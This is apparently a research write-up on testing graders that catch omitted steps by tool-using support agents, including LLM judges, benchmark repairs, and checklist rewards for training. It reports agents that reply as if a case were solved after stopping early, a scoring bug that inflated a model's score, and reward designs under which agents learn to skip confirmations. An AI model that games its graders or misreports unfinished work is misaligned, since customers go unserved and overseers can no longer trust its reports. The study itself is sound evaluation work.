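Mohammadi used paired discrimination to test five graders on the simulated support desk. The agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the item's refund policy, and confirm eligibility. It must then either refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and reply to the customer. The refund function doesn't check eligibility, so the agent can skip that step without getting an error.

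A script that always follows the procedure supplied the correct runs. They cover six scenarios, including full refunds, refunds with a restocking fee, and orders that the company had already refunded. A program then made one change to a correct run and replayed it, which produced 50 runs with each of six faults. With 100 correct runs, the test set contained 400 runs. The five graders were:

- a program with eight rules, such as "no refund without a passed eligibility check"
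- a reply-only judge, Qwen2.5 14B, which saw the customer's request and the agent's final reply
- a step judge, which was the same model with the full run and an instruction to check each step
- a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the step judge's prompt
- a majority vote over three answers from the step judge

The table shows recall for the first three, with Δ in brackets for the two judges. Δ covers the 251 faulty runs whose correct versions were also in the test set.

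| Fault | What the agent does | Eight rules | Reply-only judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 0% | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist | 100% | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Skipped precondition | Refunds without checking eligibility | 100% | 74% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
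| Ignored observation | Refunds the full price although a fee applies | 100% | 76% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Premature stop | Says it is looking into the case, but neither refunds nor escalates | 100% | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) |
| Unsupported claim | Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) |

The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge received the same text for the faulty and correct versions. It could not have detected these faults, but its recall was still between 34% and 76% because it often flagged correct runs: 23 of the 34 that ended in a refund and 10 of the 66 that ended in an escalation. Recall was highest for the two faults that occur only in refund runs. A developer who saw only the 74% recall for skipped eligibility checks would wrongly think that the judge detects most of them.

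The step judge flagged all 200 of those faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. The faulty runs included 25 silent omissions, in which the agent skipped the precondition check but the customer was due a full refund anyway. The eight rules also caught all the skipped checks, but they missed every wrong-tool fault because no rule required the agent to read the policy.

Of the other two graders, the 8-billion-parameter model flagged nearly everything, so its Δ was about zero. The majority vote took three times as long as a single answer and was no better at finding faults.

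A test can also misjudge where an omission is, as happened with premature stops. Mohammadi labelled the fault at the last step the agent took. The step judge flagged 48 of the 50 runs, but in 34 of them it gave a step number beyond the end of the run, which counted as the wrong location. In a later repeat that saved the exact numbers, the judge gave the position where the missing refund or escalation should have been in 18 of 44 detections. That answer is reasonable, and a test that scores location should accept it. The judge correctly classified only 14 of the 50 runs as premature stops, so a developer couldn't use its labels to count different kinds of omission.

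These results cover required tool calls and failures to finish a case, but not mid-conversation warnings or confirmations, because the support desk has none. The step judge may be unreliable on those, since it was weak on unsupported claims and often discussed the agent's message without checking what it said. A judge like this might find every missing lookup and still miss a fee warning that names the wrong amount.

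### What the judge sees and what it looks for

The reply-only judge and the step judge had different instructions as well as different views of the run. In October 2026, Mohammadi tested every combination of the two on the same model, with 41 more correct runs so that every faulty run had its partner:

| The judge sees | It is told to | False alarms | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
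| The reply | Judge the reply | 22.7% | 0 | 0.46 |
| The reply | Check each step | 15.6% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The judge needed to see the agent's steps to detect faults that didn't change the reply. Its instructions also affected what it caught. When it saw all the steps but had to judge only the reply, it still flagged every refund made without an eligibility check, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent never read the policy. It may have treated an unread policy as harmless when the reply looked right.

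The same experiment gave another reason to distrust recall on its own. When the model ran on a newer version of its serving software, the reply-only judge's recall on the first four faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, even though the judge's prompt hadn't changed. Δ was zero both times.

### Runs by a real agent

Scripted runs are unusually tidy, so Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B work as the support agent in 60 cases. The eight rules and a check of the outcome found faults in 13 runs, and in each the agent had stopped too early. The step judge caught only 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 planted faults in the October test. The reply-only judge caught 11, but it also flagged 18 of the other 47 runs, while the step judge flagged 4.

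The planted runs ended with "I am looking into this and will get back to you", which makes clear that the work isn't finished. In the seven runs that the step judge missed, the real agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that sounded as if the problem was solved. The sample is small, and the same model was both agent and judge. Even so, a designer should vary how the planted runs end and include some in which the agent writes as if it had done everything.

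To catch the wrong-tool faults, Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule that required the script's calls in the script's order, much like a strict comparison with a reference run. It caught all 50 wrong-tool faults and raised no false alarms on the 100 correct scripted runs, but it flagged 27 of the 47 real runs that the eight-rule checker had passed (57%). In 25 of those 27 runs the agent escalated more than once, in 17 it escalated without checking eligibility, and in 2 it fetched the customer's record twice. Some runs fell into more than one of these groups.

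All 27 may have been false alarms, depending on how one reads the procedure. It requires the agent to confirm eligibility "before moving any money", and escalating a case moves no money, so the 17 runs without a check may have been fine. A more lenient rule that allowed extra calls still flagged those 17. Even if all 17 were real omissions, the strict rule wrongly failed 10 of the other 30 runs for extra calls.

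The rule had no false alarms on the scripted runs because it was a copy of the script. A designer should therefore measure false alarms on correct runs by real agents that vary in route and wording. These should include excused runs, such as the one in which the airline customer accepts the fee in the opening message.

### Larger judges

Mohammadi's judges had only 8 and 14 billion parameters. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same method with six open models of up to 120 billion parameters. The agents worked with simulated hospital records, and a program made 416 faulty runs from 193 correct ones. Two of the eight faults were deletions:

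| Deleted action | Benchmark's own grader | Step-checking program | Six judges, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab check required before an order (38 runs) | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| The order itself, which the agent still reports as done (60 runs) | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The benchmark's grader examined the orders that agents submitted, so it caught every missing order but no missing lab checks. The step-checking program caught both, but Ghafouri had used it to select the correct runs, so its false-alarm rate on those runs was zero by design.

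The judges caught 95% of missing lab checks, but their average Δ on that fault was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct versions. Across all the correct runs, they flagged only 6%. Because the overall false-alarm rate can understate the rate for a particular omission, a designer should compute Δ separately for each required step.

Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields in a request, to check that judges weren't simply reacting to any change in a run. These edits had little effect. For the airline, an equivalent test would be to reword the fee warning or add a baggage lookup, then confirm that the grader still passes the run.

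Frontier models can detect faults very well when they are told what to check. In the 637 pairs built by Sanayei and colleagues, a grading system based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected 97% of faults and flagged 2% of the correct versions, for a Δ of 0.95. The faults covered 13 types, one of which was a deleted tool call. For each pair, the system received a single checklist item about the behaviour being tested, such as whether a particular call had succeeded. The test therefore measured whether the grader could confirm that a named action was missing, not whether it could work out which actions were required.

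The system's method for confirming an absence is worth copying. To establish that the agent never called a tool, code checks every recorded call. A search that finds nothing doesn't count as proof, because it may have covered only part of the run or used the wrong words. To confirm that a warning is missing, the grader would have to read every message the agent sent before the deadline. The system had more trouble with late actions, and Δ fell to 0.69 when the test moved a required call to after the agent's final reply. That is a good reason to test late confirmations separately from missing ones.

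### Precision when omissions are rare

Half or more of the runs in a deletion test are usually faulty. In normal use omissions may be rare, which lowers *precision*, the share of flags that are correct:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate, and p is the share of runs that contain an omission.

Mohammadi's step judge flagged none of 100 correct runs, but that doesn't prove its false-alarm rate is zero. If the true rate were 3.6%, it would still have a chance of about 0.964¹⁰⁰, or 2.5%, of passing all 100. This makes 3.6% the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. With the judge's overall recall of 85.7% and faults in 5% of runs, precision at that upper end would be

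0.857 × 0.05 / (0.857 × 0.05 + 0.0362 × 0.95) = 0.55

so nearly half of the flags would be wrong. More correct runs would narrow the uncertainty. The next table assumes the same recall and no false alarms in the test:

| Correct runs tested | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Precision if 5% of runs are faulty | Precision if 1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 55% | 19% |
| 370 | 1.0% | 82% | 47% |
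| 1,000 | 0.37% | 92% | 70% |

These are the worst plausible values, and the judge may do better. But a designer who plans to let the judge automatically fail runs for a rare omission needs hundreds of correct test runs rather than dozens. The clinical judges had the same problem with rare faults. Ghafouri estimated that 63% of the best judge's warnings would be right if 5% of runs were faulty, but only 25% if 1% were.

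### Reading the runs that passed

A deletion test covers only the omissions that its author thought of. If the designer forgot the fee warning when writing the checklist, they probably won't think to delete it in the test either, and the grader will get a perfect score. Someone else can help by using the policy or customer complaints to choose which steps to delete. It is more reliable to have people read a sample of the runs that the grader passed.

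This reading also lets reviewers estimate recall in normal use. Suppose the grader flags 60 of 1,000 cancellation runs, and reviewers confirm that 40 of the flags are right. They then read 100 of the 940 passed runs, chosen at random, and find 2 omissions. That suggests about 19 omissions among all the passed runs, so recall is roughly 40/(40 + 19), or 68%. The estimate is rough because the sample contains only 2 omissions. The true number missed could plausibly be from 2 to 66, which puts recall between 38% and 95%. A sample this size can reveal a serious gap but is too small to show that one grader is slightly better than another.

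Ghafouri ran the step-checking program on 587 unedited runs that the hospital benchmark had accepted, and the program flagged 9 of them (1.5%). In each, the agent was right not to place an order but had never retrieved the lab result that justified the decision. A random sample of 50 runs would have about a 53% chance of including at least one instance of a fault this common, and a sample of 200 would have a 95% chance.

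Reviewers should record exactly what they find, because a total can include problems that aren't omissions. Sharma and colleagues found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs that had earned full marks. Those violations include sending a message and making a tool call at the same time, which breaks the agent's instructions but seldom matters to a customer. *AgentLens* (2026) classes 0.5% to 23.2% of successful coding runs as "lucky passes", depending on the model. That category includes inefficient work such as blind retries, so the percentages aren't omission rates.

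A random sample is best for estimating recall, but a designer can find more omissions by also choosing some runs deliberately. Good candidates include cancellations with high fees, unusually short runs and cases in which two graders disagree. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes regular audits of training runs in which the developers reconstruct the output of the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment and check what it actually does.

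Reviewers should first read the policy and the conversation without seeing the grader's checklist or verdict. Otherwise they are likely to look for the same steps as the grader and miss the same omissions. When they find an omission that the grader missed, the designer can add the missing step to the checklist, then delete that step from several correct runs to test whether the grader now catches the omission.

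## What references cost to write and maintain

Each time reviewers find an omission in a passed run, the designer has to add a checklist item, add a deletion test and recheck old scores. A reference therefore keeps costing money after it is written. The designer pays to write it, have someone else review it, fix mistakes found during runs, and update it when the policy or the tools change.

### Writing and reviewing

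Sharma and colleagues counted 1,145 hand-written criteria for the 93 τ²-bench tasks in their sample, or about 12 per task. If each criterion took five minutes to write, which is only a guess, the criteria alone would have taken about 95 hours.

Three experts checked benchmark verdicts for Vaghasiya and colleagues, spending a combined 89 hours on 496 tasks, or 10.8 minutes per task. If all three read every run, each spent less than four minutes on it. They disagreed with 92 verdicts, which is about 58 minutes of expert time per disputed verdict, excluding repairs. They were judging only whether the agent had achieved the user's goal. Looking for skipped warnings probably takes longer, because the reviewer has to know the policy and read every message.

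For an end-state check, an annotator solves each task once and records the writes. For a reference run, an expert holds the whole conversation, and someone then marks the required steps. A checklist takes longest for the first task, because the designer has to decide each trigger, deadline and excuse. Later tasks can reuse items, such as the fee warning for any cancellation task, so the designer writes only the new ones.

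### After one policy change

Suppose the invented airline has 100 cancellation tasks, 60 with the $75 fee and 40 with free cancellation. The airline then decides that agents must state the cancellation fee on every fare, even when it is zero.

The end-state checks need no changes, because a correct run leaves the same database as before, but they still can't detect a missing warning.

The 40 reference runs with free tickets now lack a required step. An expert has to record them again or add a sentence such as "there is no charge for cancelling" to each. Until then, a strict comparison will fail an agent that gives the new warning in a separate message, and a judge that relies on the old run may pass an agent that leaves the warning out.

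In the checklist, the designer edits one item, changing its trigger from "a booking that carries a fee" to "any booking" and adding a statement that cancelling is free to its evidence. The designer also has to ask the airline whether the excuse still applies to customers who already know the fee. If someone has copied the item into every task's list, the designer has to correct 100 copies.

Other changes affect the forms differently:

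| Change | End-state checks | Reference runs | Checklist with shared items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must state the fee on every fare | Nothing | 40 runs | 1 item |
| The fee rises from $75 to $90 | 60 listed refund amounts | 60 runs | Nothing, if the grader reads the fee from the database |
| The cancellation function gets a new name | 100 lists of writes | 100 runs | Each item that names the function |
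| Agents must ask why the customer is cancelling | Nothing, unless the database stores the reason | 100 runs | 1 new item |

A script can handle the renamed function. The new question needs an expert, because the customer's answer may change the rest of the conversation.

The runs used to test the grader need updating too. Under the new policy, 40 of the old "correct" runs omit a required action, so the designer can no longer use them to measure false alarms.

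When a policy is large, even finding the references that a change affects takes work. The banking tasks that Barres and colleagues added in τ³-bench draw on 698 documents, and a change to one document could affect many tasks. If each checklist item quotes the passage that requires it, as Qin and colleagues' generated items do, the designer can search for the items that quote the changed document.

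References can also go out of date even when nobody has changed the policy. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, changed 28 tasks in version 2.1, some because they had gone out of date and others because their instructions didn't match their tests. In one task, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but the tests checked for output from Spark SQL, a different system. Work by Z.AI, an outside company, contributed to 11 of the 28 fixes. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench fixed another 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because every model in the latest generation solved them on all five attempts. Each task has its own changelog, which makes it easy to tell whether two scores come from the same reference.

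### Two years of repairs to τ-bench

τ-bench came out in June 2024, and its airline and retail tasks went into τ²-bench a year later with many of their errors. In December 2025, *SABER* reported a manual review of every task in both domains. Errors had capped scores at roughly 70% in airline and 92% in retail. The instructions for the simulated customer were also incomplete in 31 of 50 airline tasks and 53 of 115 retail tasks. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card", for example, while having two on file.

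The review lists 24 corrections to airline answer keys and 18 to retail ones. Some fit more than one description, but counting each once by its main fault gives:

| Fault in the answer key | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| It accepted one path or outcome when several were correct | 5 | 11 |
| It contained an irreversible action taken too early | 5 | 2 |
| It lacked a required action | 4 | 0 |
| It gave compensation that the policy forbids | 2 | 0 |
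| It had wrong details or unsuitable lookups and calculations | 8 | 5 |

The early actions are the most awkward for anyone looking for skipped confirmations. In one airline task, a customer had two flights on the same day, and the key cancelled one of them before the customer had chosen. An agent that asked which flight to cancel, and was told the other one, would have failed for a "missing" cancellation. Where a key lacked an action, an agent could wrongly pass by doing nothing.

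Repairs can also be debatable. In another task, the customer says that someone approved the cancellation by phone. In the original key, the agent looks up the booking and stops, while in the corrected key it cancels the booking. But the only evidence of the approval is the customer's word, and an airline might well want the agent to refuse.

Of three models, GPT-5 had the lowest score on the original airline tasks (45.3%) and the highest on the corrected ones (78.9%). Fairer answer keys explain only part of that gain, because the review also added missing details to the customers' instructions, which made some tasks easier.

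Barres announced τ³-bench on 18 March 2026. Barres and colleagues credit many of its task fixes to the Amazon team behind the 2025 review and to other users, including Anthropic. The fixes corrected expected actions, removed ambiguities and tightened the grading criteria. For *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton HAL took the easier course of dropping the faulty tasks from the original benchmark. Some of the dropped tasks required actions on dates that had already passed.

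The benchmark still contained errors. By October 2026, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) had found 6 airline tasks and 12 retail tasks that no agent could solve reliably in *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark. These were about 11% of the tasks in those domains. Six of these 18 tasks had more than one correct outcome because the customer's instructions left out a detail such as the refund method. The key for one of the six also included a journey of seven and a half hours for a customer who wanted at most three. In another case, an action needed for one task had been put in the next task's key, so the first key lacked a necessary step and the second required a step that nobody had asked for.

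Another of the 18 was the task with the wrong total of $1,628, which Vaghasiya and colleagues had found separately. The Amazon team had already corrected the expected flight change in a task with the same booking number, which may have been the same one. So at least two groups, and possibly three, paid experts to read the same task.

Two of the repair efforts seem to contradict each other. *SABER* changed three retail keys in which the agent exchanged an item for an identical one, because the policy required a different version of the product. Yano and colleagues found three retail tasks in which the agent had to refuse such an exchange, and changed them to allow it because they could find no such rule in the policy. The wording may have changed between releases, or the two groups may have read it differently. Anyone who repairs a task should record the policy sentence they relied on, so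 that the next person doesn't undo the repair by accident.

To find faulty tasks, Yano and colleagues ran each task three times with a strong open model, GLM-5.2, and examined those that failed at least twice. This saves expert time but finds only keys that are too strict. If a key lets an agent skip a confirmation, the runs pass and nobody examines them. Repairing references this way therefore reduces false alarms without improving recall, so the upkeep budget must also cover reading a sample of passed runs.

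The repairs raised pass rates substantially for strong models. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 27.8% of attempts at the six airline tasks before the repair and 77.8% afterwards. The later figure comes from the Japanese version, but the change of language probably doesn't explain the gain, because the same model did worse in Japanese than in English on the unchanged airline tasks. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because there were only six tasks, with three attempts at each.

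The scoring code also needed repair. If an agent returned an empty response, τ-bench treated it as a technical fault, retried up to three times, and then left the attempt out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its 150 airline attempts this way and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted these attempts as failures, it scored 28.7%. This bug is especially serious in a grader meant to detect missing actions, because it excludes runs in which the agent did nothing.

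### AgentPex, a reference written by a model

A designer can avoid much of the writing by giving it to a language model. AgentPex, the system that Sharma and colleagues released in March 2026, needs no hand-written answer key. It reads the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the user's request, and derives six kinds of expectation from them:

- *Output rules* cover what the agent says, including required confirmations.
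- *Transition rules* cover the order of steps and which steps may occur together.
- *Forbidden edges* are pairs of tool calls that must not follow one another.
- *Argument rules* come from the tool descriptions and cover the values the agent may pass to each tool.
- The *predicted plan* is the sequence of tool calls expected for this request.
- The *predicted final state* is what should be true if the agent carries out the plan.

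The model writes the last two separately for each task, and the others apply to any task under the same instructions. For the airline it produced 68 output rules and 36 transition rules. Seven evaluators then score the run from 0 to 100. Six of them each cover one kind of expectation, and the seventh checks whether the values in tool calls came from the conversation. Code checks each pair of consecutive calls against the forbidden edges, so it would miss a violation if a harmless lookup came between the two calls.

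Of the items in this list, only the output rules can reveal a skipped confirmation. The predicted plan contains only tool calls, so it can't include a question to the customer. The prompt for transition rules excludes confirmation policies, even though "get a yes before cancelling" is a rule about order. The evaluator deducts fewer marks for omissions that leave the final state correct, because it treats a procedural violation as severe if it affects the final state and as moderate otherwise.

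The seven scores are combined with a *gated minimum*:

score = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores)

Critical evaluators have a weight of 3, important ones 2 and the rest 1. The output rules and the predicted plan are always critical, and the final state becomes critical if the outcome is wrong. Suppose the faulty airline run gets 60 for its output and 100 from every other evaluator, and that the weights are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The weighted average is

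(3 × 60 + 10 × 100)/13 = 90.8

but the final score is 60, because it can't exceed the lowest critical score. This is milder than ordinary gating, which would give the run 0, but the cap still keeps the high marks elsewhere from hiding the omission.

Grading a run took about nine calls to GPT-5 mini, 78,000 tokens and 139 seconds, and cost about $0.019. Grading a thousand runs would cost about $19, while experts would need 180 hours to grade them at 10.8 minutes each. Extracting the general rules takes about 35,000 more tokens, but only once for each set of instructions.

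### What AgentPex found

Sharma and colleagues graded 424 τ²-bench runs by three models. Their best-known result is that 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that had earned full marks contained violations. That result mostly concerns violations other than omissions. Of the 723 violations they counted for that model, 449 were cases of sending text to the user in the same message as a tool call, which happened in 128 of its 140 runs.

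Three of the reported faults are missing actions:

| Missing action | Cases | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the records again after a change | 30 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Using the calculator tool for a sum | 11 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Verifying the customer's identity before changing an account | 7 | o4-mini |

These counts come from all the runs, including those the benchmark marked as failed, so they don't show how many of the 58 contained an omission. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the missing checks and calculations make up less than 6% of the violations.

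The seven missing identity checks are the clearest failures, and no other model in the sample made them. The skipped checks after a change partly reflect steps that AgentPex put in its own plans. The missing calculations are open to argument too. In one, the agent correctly wrote that $248 and $259 make $507. Sharma and colleagues count this as a breach because the agent had to use the calculator, whereas *SABER* deleted several calculator calls from answer keys as unnecessary. A developer who cares mainly about customers would probably ignore a correct sum, but skipping the calculator could matter in a long invoice.

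AgentPex is a poor substitute for hand-written outcomes. Sharma and colleagues tested whether its output score alone could predict which runs the benchmark had marked as failures. The score averaged 56.9 for failed runs and 70.2 for successful ones, and the AUROC was 0.680, where guessing would give 0.5. Flagging every run below 65 caught 48% of the failures, and finding the rest would still require an end-state check. However, this test shows little about how well AgentPex finds silent omissions, because the benchmark doesn't count those as failures, and even a perfect detector of skipped confirmations would often disagree with it.

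The only direct evidence of AgentPex's accuracy comes from a few spot checks on telecom runs. Human annotators read 13 reported violations of the output rules and agreed with all of them, but with a sample that small, up to a quarter of such reports could still be wrong. The annotators read only two runs that AgentPex had marked compliant, which is too few to estimate how many violations it misses.

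### What the model leaves out or adds

A model can write down only the duties it finds or guesses. AgentPex's general rules cover only what the instructions state, so they will usually miss unstated duties such as deleting a decrypted copy. People who write references by hand can forget such duties too, but they can draw on complaints, past incidents and conversations with the policy's owner.

A model can also drop a rule's condition, as it did in one of the ten spot-checked rules. If the true rate were 10%, about ten of the airline's 104 output and transition rules would be too broad, though a sample of ten is consistent with a rate anywhere from almost zero to over 40%. Even one such rule can cause many false alarms. A fee-warning rule without its condition would raise one on nearly every correct run with a free ticket, and these alarms would look like a real pattern in the agent's behaviour.

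Another ten-item check found one passage of the instructions, about data formatting, that had not been turned into a rule. That omission hardly matters, but omitting the sentence on confirmations would leave no rule that could detect the faulty airline run.

Predicted plans tend to have the opposite problem of requiring too much. In the example of the customer with seven reservations, the plan lists the lookups in one order, and the evaluator's instructions treat steps out of order as discrepancies, even though an agent could fetch the reservations in any of 5,040 equally good orders. The evaluator gives credit when the expected information appears in the result of a different call, which removes some false alarms. But if the plan includes an unnecessary step, such as a second look at bookings whose cancellation the system has already confirmed, that step still counts as missing when the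 agent skips it. Because the plan is critical, this can lower the score of the whole run.

The predicted final state can't correct a bad plan, because the model has to make that state agree with the plan. If the plan wrongly includes a refund, the predicted state will include it too.

Most of these problems take little work to reduce. A person who spent two minutes on each of the 104 airline rules would need about three and a half hours per version of the policy, and could start with the rules about payments, cancellations and identity checks. Sharma and colleagues suggest using a stronger model to extract the rules and a cheaper one to check runs against them, though they used GPT-5 mini for both in their own tests. The stronger model would add little to the total cost because extraction happens once, while checking happens for every run.

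After a policy change, the designer should compare the new list of rules with the old one line by line, because the model may add the wider fee warning correctly but also drop or reword an unrelated rule.

### The three forms side by side

The table assumes that people write or review the references. Drafting with a model lowers the writing cost, most of all for checklists.

| | End-state check | Reference run | Required-step checklist |
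|---|---|---|---|
| Writing cost | Low: one list of writes or conditions per task | High: a full expert run per task, with the required steps marked | High for the first task, then low where tasks share items |
| Upkeep | Low when only messages change; new keys when amounts, tools or outcomes change | High: an expert edits or records again every affected run | Low with shared items; high if each task has its own copy |
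| Omissions it can detect | Missing writes, and missing approvals if the system records them | Steps the expert took, including messages if the grader compares them | Any step on the list, including warnings and confirmations |
| Typical false alarm | The agent uses a different but acceptable payment card | The agent takes another valid route or skips one of the expert's habits | The grader demands a fee warning on a ticket where none was required |

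## Using the grades as a training reward

A flawed checklist gives a developer a misleading score. If the developer also trains the agent on that score, the flaw changes how the agent behaves. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent attempts each task many times, a grader gives each run a score that serves as the *reward*, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring runs more common.

The agent can therefore learn to skip any step whose absence the grader misses, and false alarms can teach it to ask needless questions.

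### How much asking is worth

Suppose half the reward comes from the end state and half from the averaged six-item checklist. The correct airline run earns 1, and the faulty run earns

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4/6 = 0.83

The warning and the yes are therefore worth 0.17 together. Developers sometimes subtract a little for each message, to keep agents brief. If the agent sends the warning and the question separately and each message costs *c*, skipping both pays when 2*c* is more than 0.17, or when *c* is more than 0.083. Other reward designs move that threshold:

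| Reward, before message costs | Correct run | Faulty run | Skipping pays if a message costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half end state, half averaged checklist | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| Half and half, with a weight of 5 on the cancellation item | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.050 |
| Half and half, with the cancellation item credited only after a yes | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
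| Whole run gated on the warning and the yes | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 |

The rule in the fourth row comes from *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a method for training agents on checklists. Under this rule, an item earns credit only if the items it depends on were already complete.

These thresholds assume a perfect grader. A real one sometimes credits a missing step or fails a completed one, which reduces the value of asking to 0.17 × Δ, where Δ is the grader's paired discrimination on the two items. With a Δ of 0.70, skipping earns more reward once the penalty per message exceeds 0.058. A judge that reads only the agent's last message has a Δ of 0 here, so any message penalty favours skipping.

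Asking is worth more when some customers would refuse the fee, because an agent that never asks cancels their bookings against their wishes and also loses the half of the grade based on the end state. If 20% of the simulated customers would refuse, asking is worth 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.27 on average, compared with 0.17 in a training set where every customer agrees.

### A step that no run takes

Many developers train agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of runs of the same task and gives run *i*, with reward *Rᵢ*, an *advantage*:

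Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group)

Training makes the actions in runs with a positive advantage more likely and those in runs with a negative advantage less likely. If every run in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls tasks that produce such groups "zero-variance prompts".

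A checklist item can also have no effect on training when the rewards differ. Suppose all eight runs in a group skip the warning and the yes, and four of them also leave out the refund message. Four runs get 0.83 and four get 0.75, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and the agent learns to state the refund. Skipping the warning and the yes lowers every run's reward by the same 0.17, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the average, so giving those two items more weight wouldn't help.

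If each run independently includes the step with probability *p*, a group of *G* runs contains both kinds of run with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Share of runs that ask | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 38% |
| 10% | 57% | 99% |

Larger groups help with steps the agent rarely takes, but not with steps it never takes. Gating makes the problem worse. If the agent gives the warning in 10% of runs and independently gets a yes in 10%, only 1% of runs pass the gate, so in most groups of eight, every run scores zero.

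*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a language model from the company Reflection, includes an approximate equation for how fast a behaviour spreads during this kind of training:

dL/dt ≈ k × g × π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of runs that show the behaviour, L is the log-odds of that share, g is how many standard deviations the behaviour's reward lies above that of the alternatives, and k is a constant of the training recipe. For the same g, an agent that asks in 1% of runs would at first learn to ask about 25 times more slowly than one that asks in half of them. If no runs show the behaviour, π stays at 0.

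The usual remedy is to first train the model to imitate example runs that include the missing step, which is called *supervised fine-tuning*. Reflection did this because its model rarely declined to answer factual questions when it didn't know the answer. The company fine-tuned the model on examples, 66% of which were refusals to guess, before starting reinforcement learning. It also sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded questions on which all 16 earned the same reward. During reinforcement learning, the model gave fewer confident wrong answers, while its accuracy on questions it knew the answers to stayed about the same. This evidence concerns short factual answers in chat, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that never warns of a fee.

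People can create demonstrations for agents by correcting runs as they happen. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on phone agents from the manufacturer vivo, describes a process in which a model proposes each step and a person approves or changes it before the phone carries it out. A person who knows the policy could add a missing confirmation at that point. As with reference runs, a correct end state alone doesn't make a run a suitable demonstration.

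The developer can also put a hint in the prompt during training, such as "check whether a fee applies before you cancel". *AutoScaffold* (2026) shows that such guidance restores the signal by turning some failures into successes. If the guidance is so strong that every run succeeds, the signal vanishes again. A developer who uses a hint also has to test the agent without it, in case the agent has learned to check only when the prompt reminds it.

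### Training agents on checklists and expert runs

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of checklist rewards for agents. They started with 8,000 recorded dialogues between users and tool-using agents. GPT-5 wrote a checklist for every turn of each dialogue, at about $0.10 per dialogue. During training, a 30-billion-parameter model judged the checklist items and simulated the results of any tool call the recordings didn't cover.

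Starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already imitated a separate set of dialogues, they compared more imitation with reinforcement learning on the same data:

| Benchmark | More imitation | Checklist reward |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 23.5% | 27.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 19.5% | 36.4% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 12.1% | 16.9% |
| ToolSandbox, overall score | 55.3 | 68.2 |

The gains are real, but they don't show that the agents skipped fewer confirmations, because τ²-bench mostly scores the end state and ToolSandbox doesn't cover mandatory confirmation. GPT-5 wrote the checklists from the recorded dialogues, so if the recorded agent omitted a warning, the checklist probably omits it too.

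Zhang and colleagues also compared scoring the whole run, each turn and each step. Scoring each step gave the fastest early progress, but training then collapsed, while scoring the whole run kept improving the agent. They attribute the collapse to noise in the judge's verdicts and the simulated tools. For omissions, their result suggests penalising the cancellation call itself, where the agent went wrong, only on checks that code can make reliably, such as whether a recorded approval came before the call.

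Most other experiments concern chat answers. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences derived from checklists for 130,000 user instructions. The model improved on all five benchmarks, including a rise from 78.1% to 84.1% on InFoBench, which tests whether answers meet detailed requirements. None of the other automatic scoring methods improved all five. For chat requests with about 22 requirements each, Reflection found that rewarding only answers that met every requirement produced more complete answers than averaging did. That favours gating, provided the model already succeeds often enough for groups to contain both passing and failing answers.

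A reference run can also supply the reward. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which targets reasoning problems, gives the model an expert's solution up to some step and rewards it for how closely its next action resembles the expert's. In the airline task, the model would see the conversation up to the fetched booking, and cancelling there would earn a low reward because the expert's next action was a warning. Because similarity is graded, attempts that all fall short can still earn different rewards. But the method would also penalise a correct agent that took another valid route.

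### Needless questions

Rewarding the agent every time it asks for confirmation teaches it to ask before every action. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites long-standing research on human error showing that frequent confirmation prompts lead to alarm fatigue and over-reliance on the machine, which supports OpenAI's concern about automatic approval.

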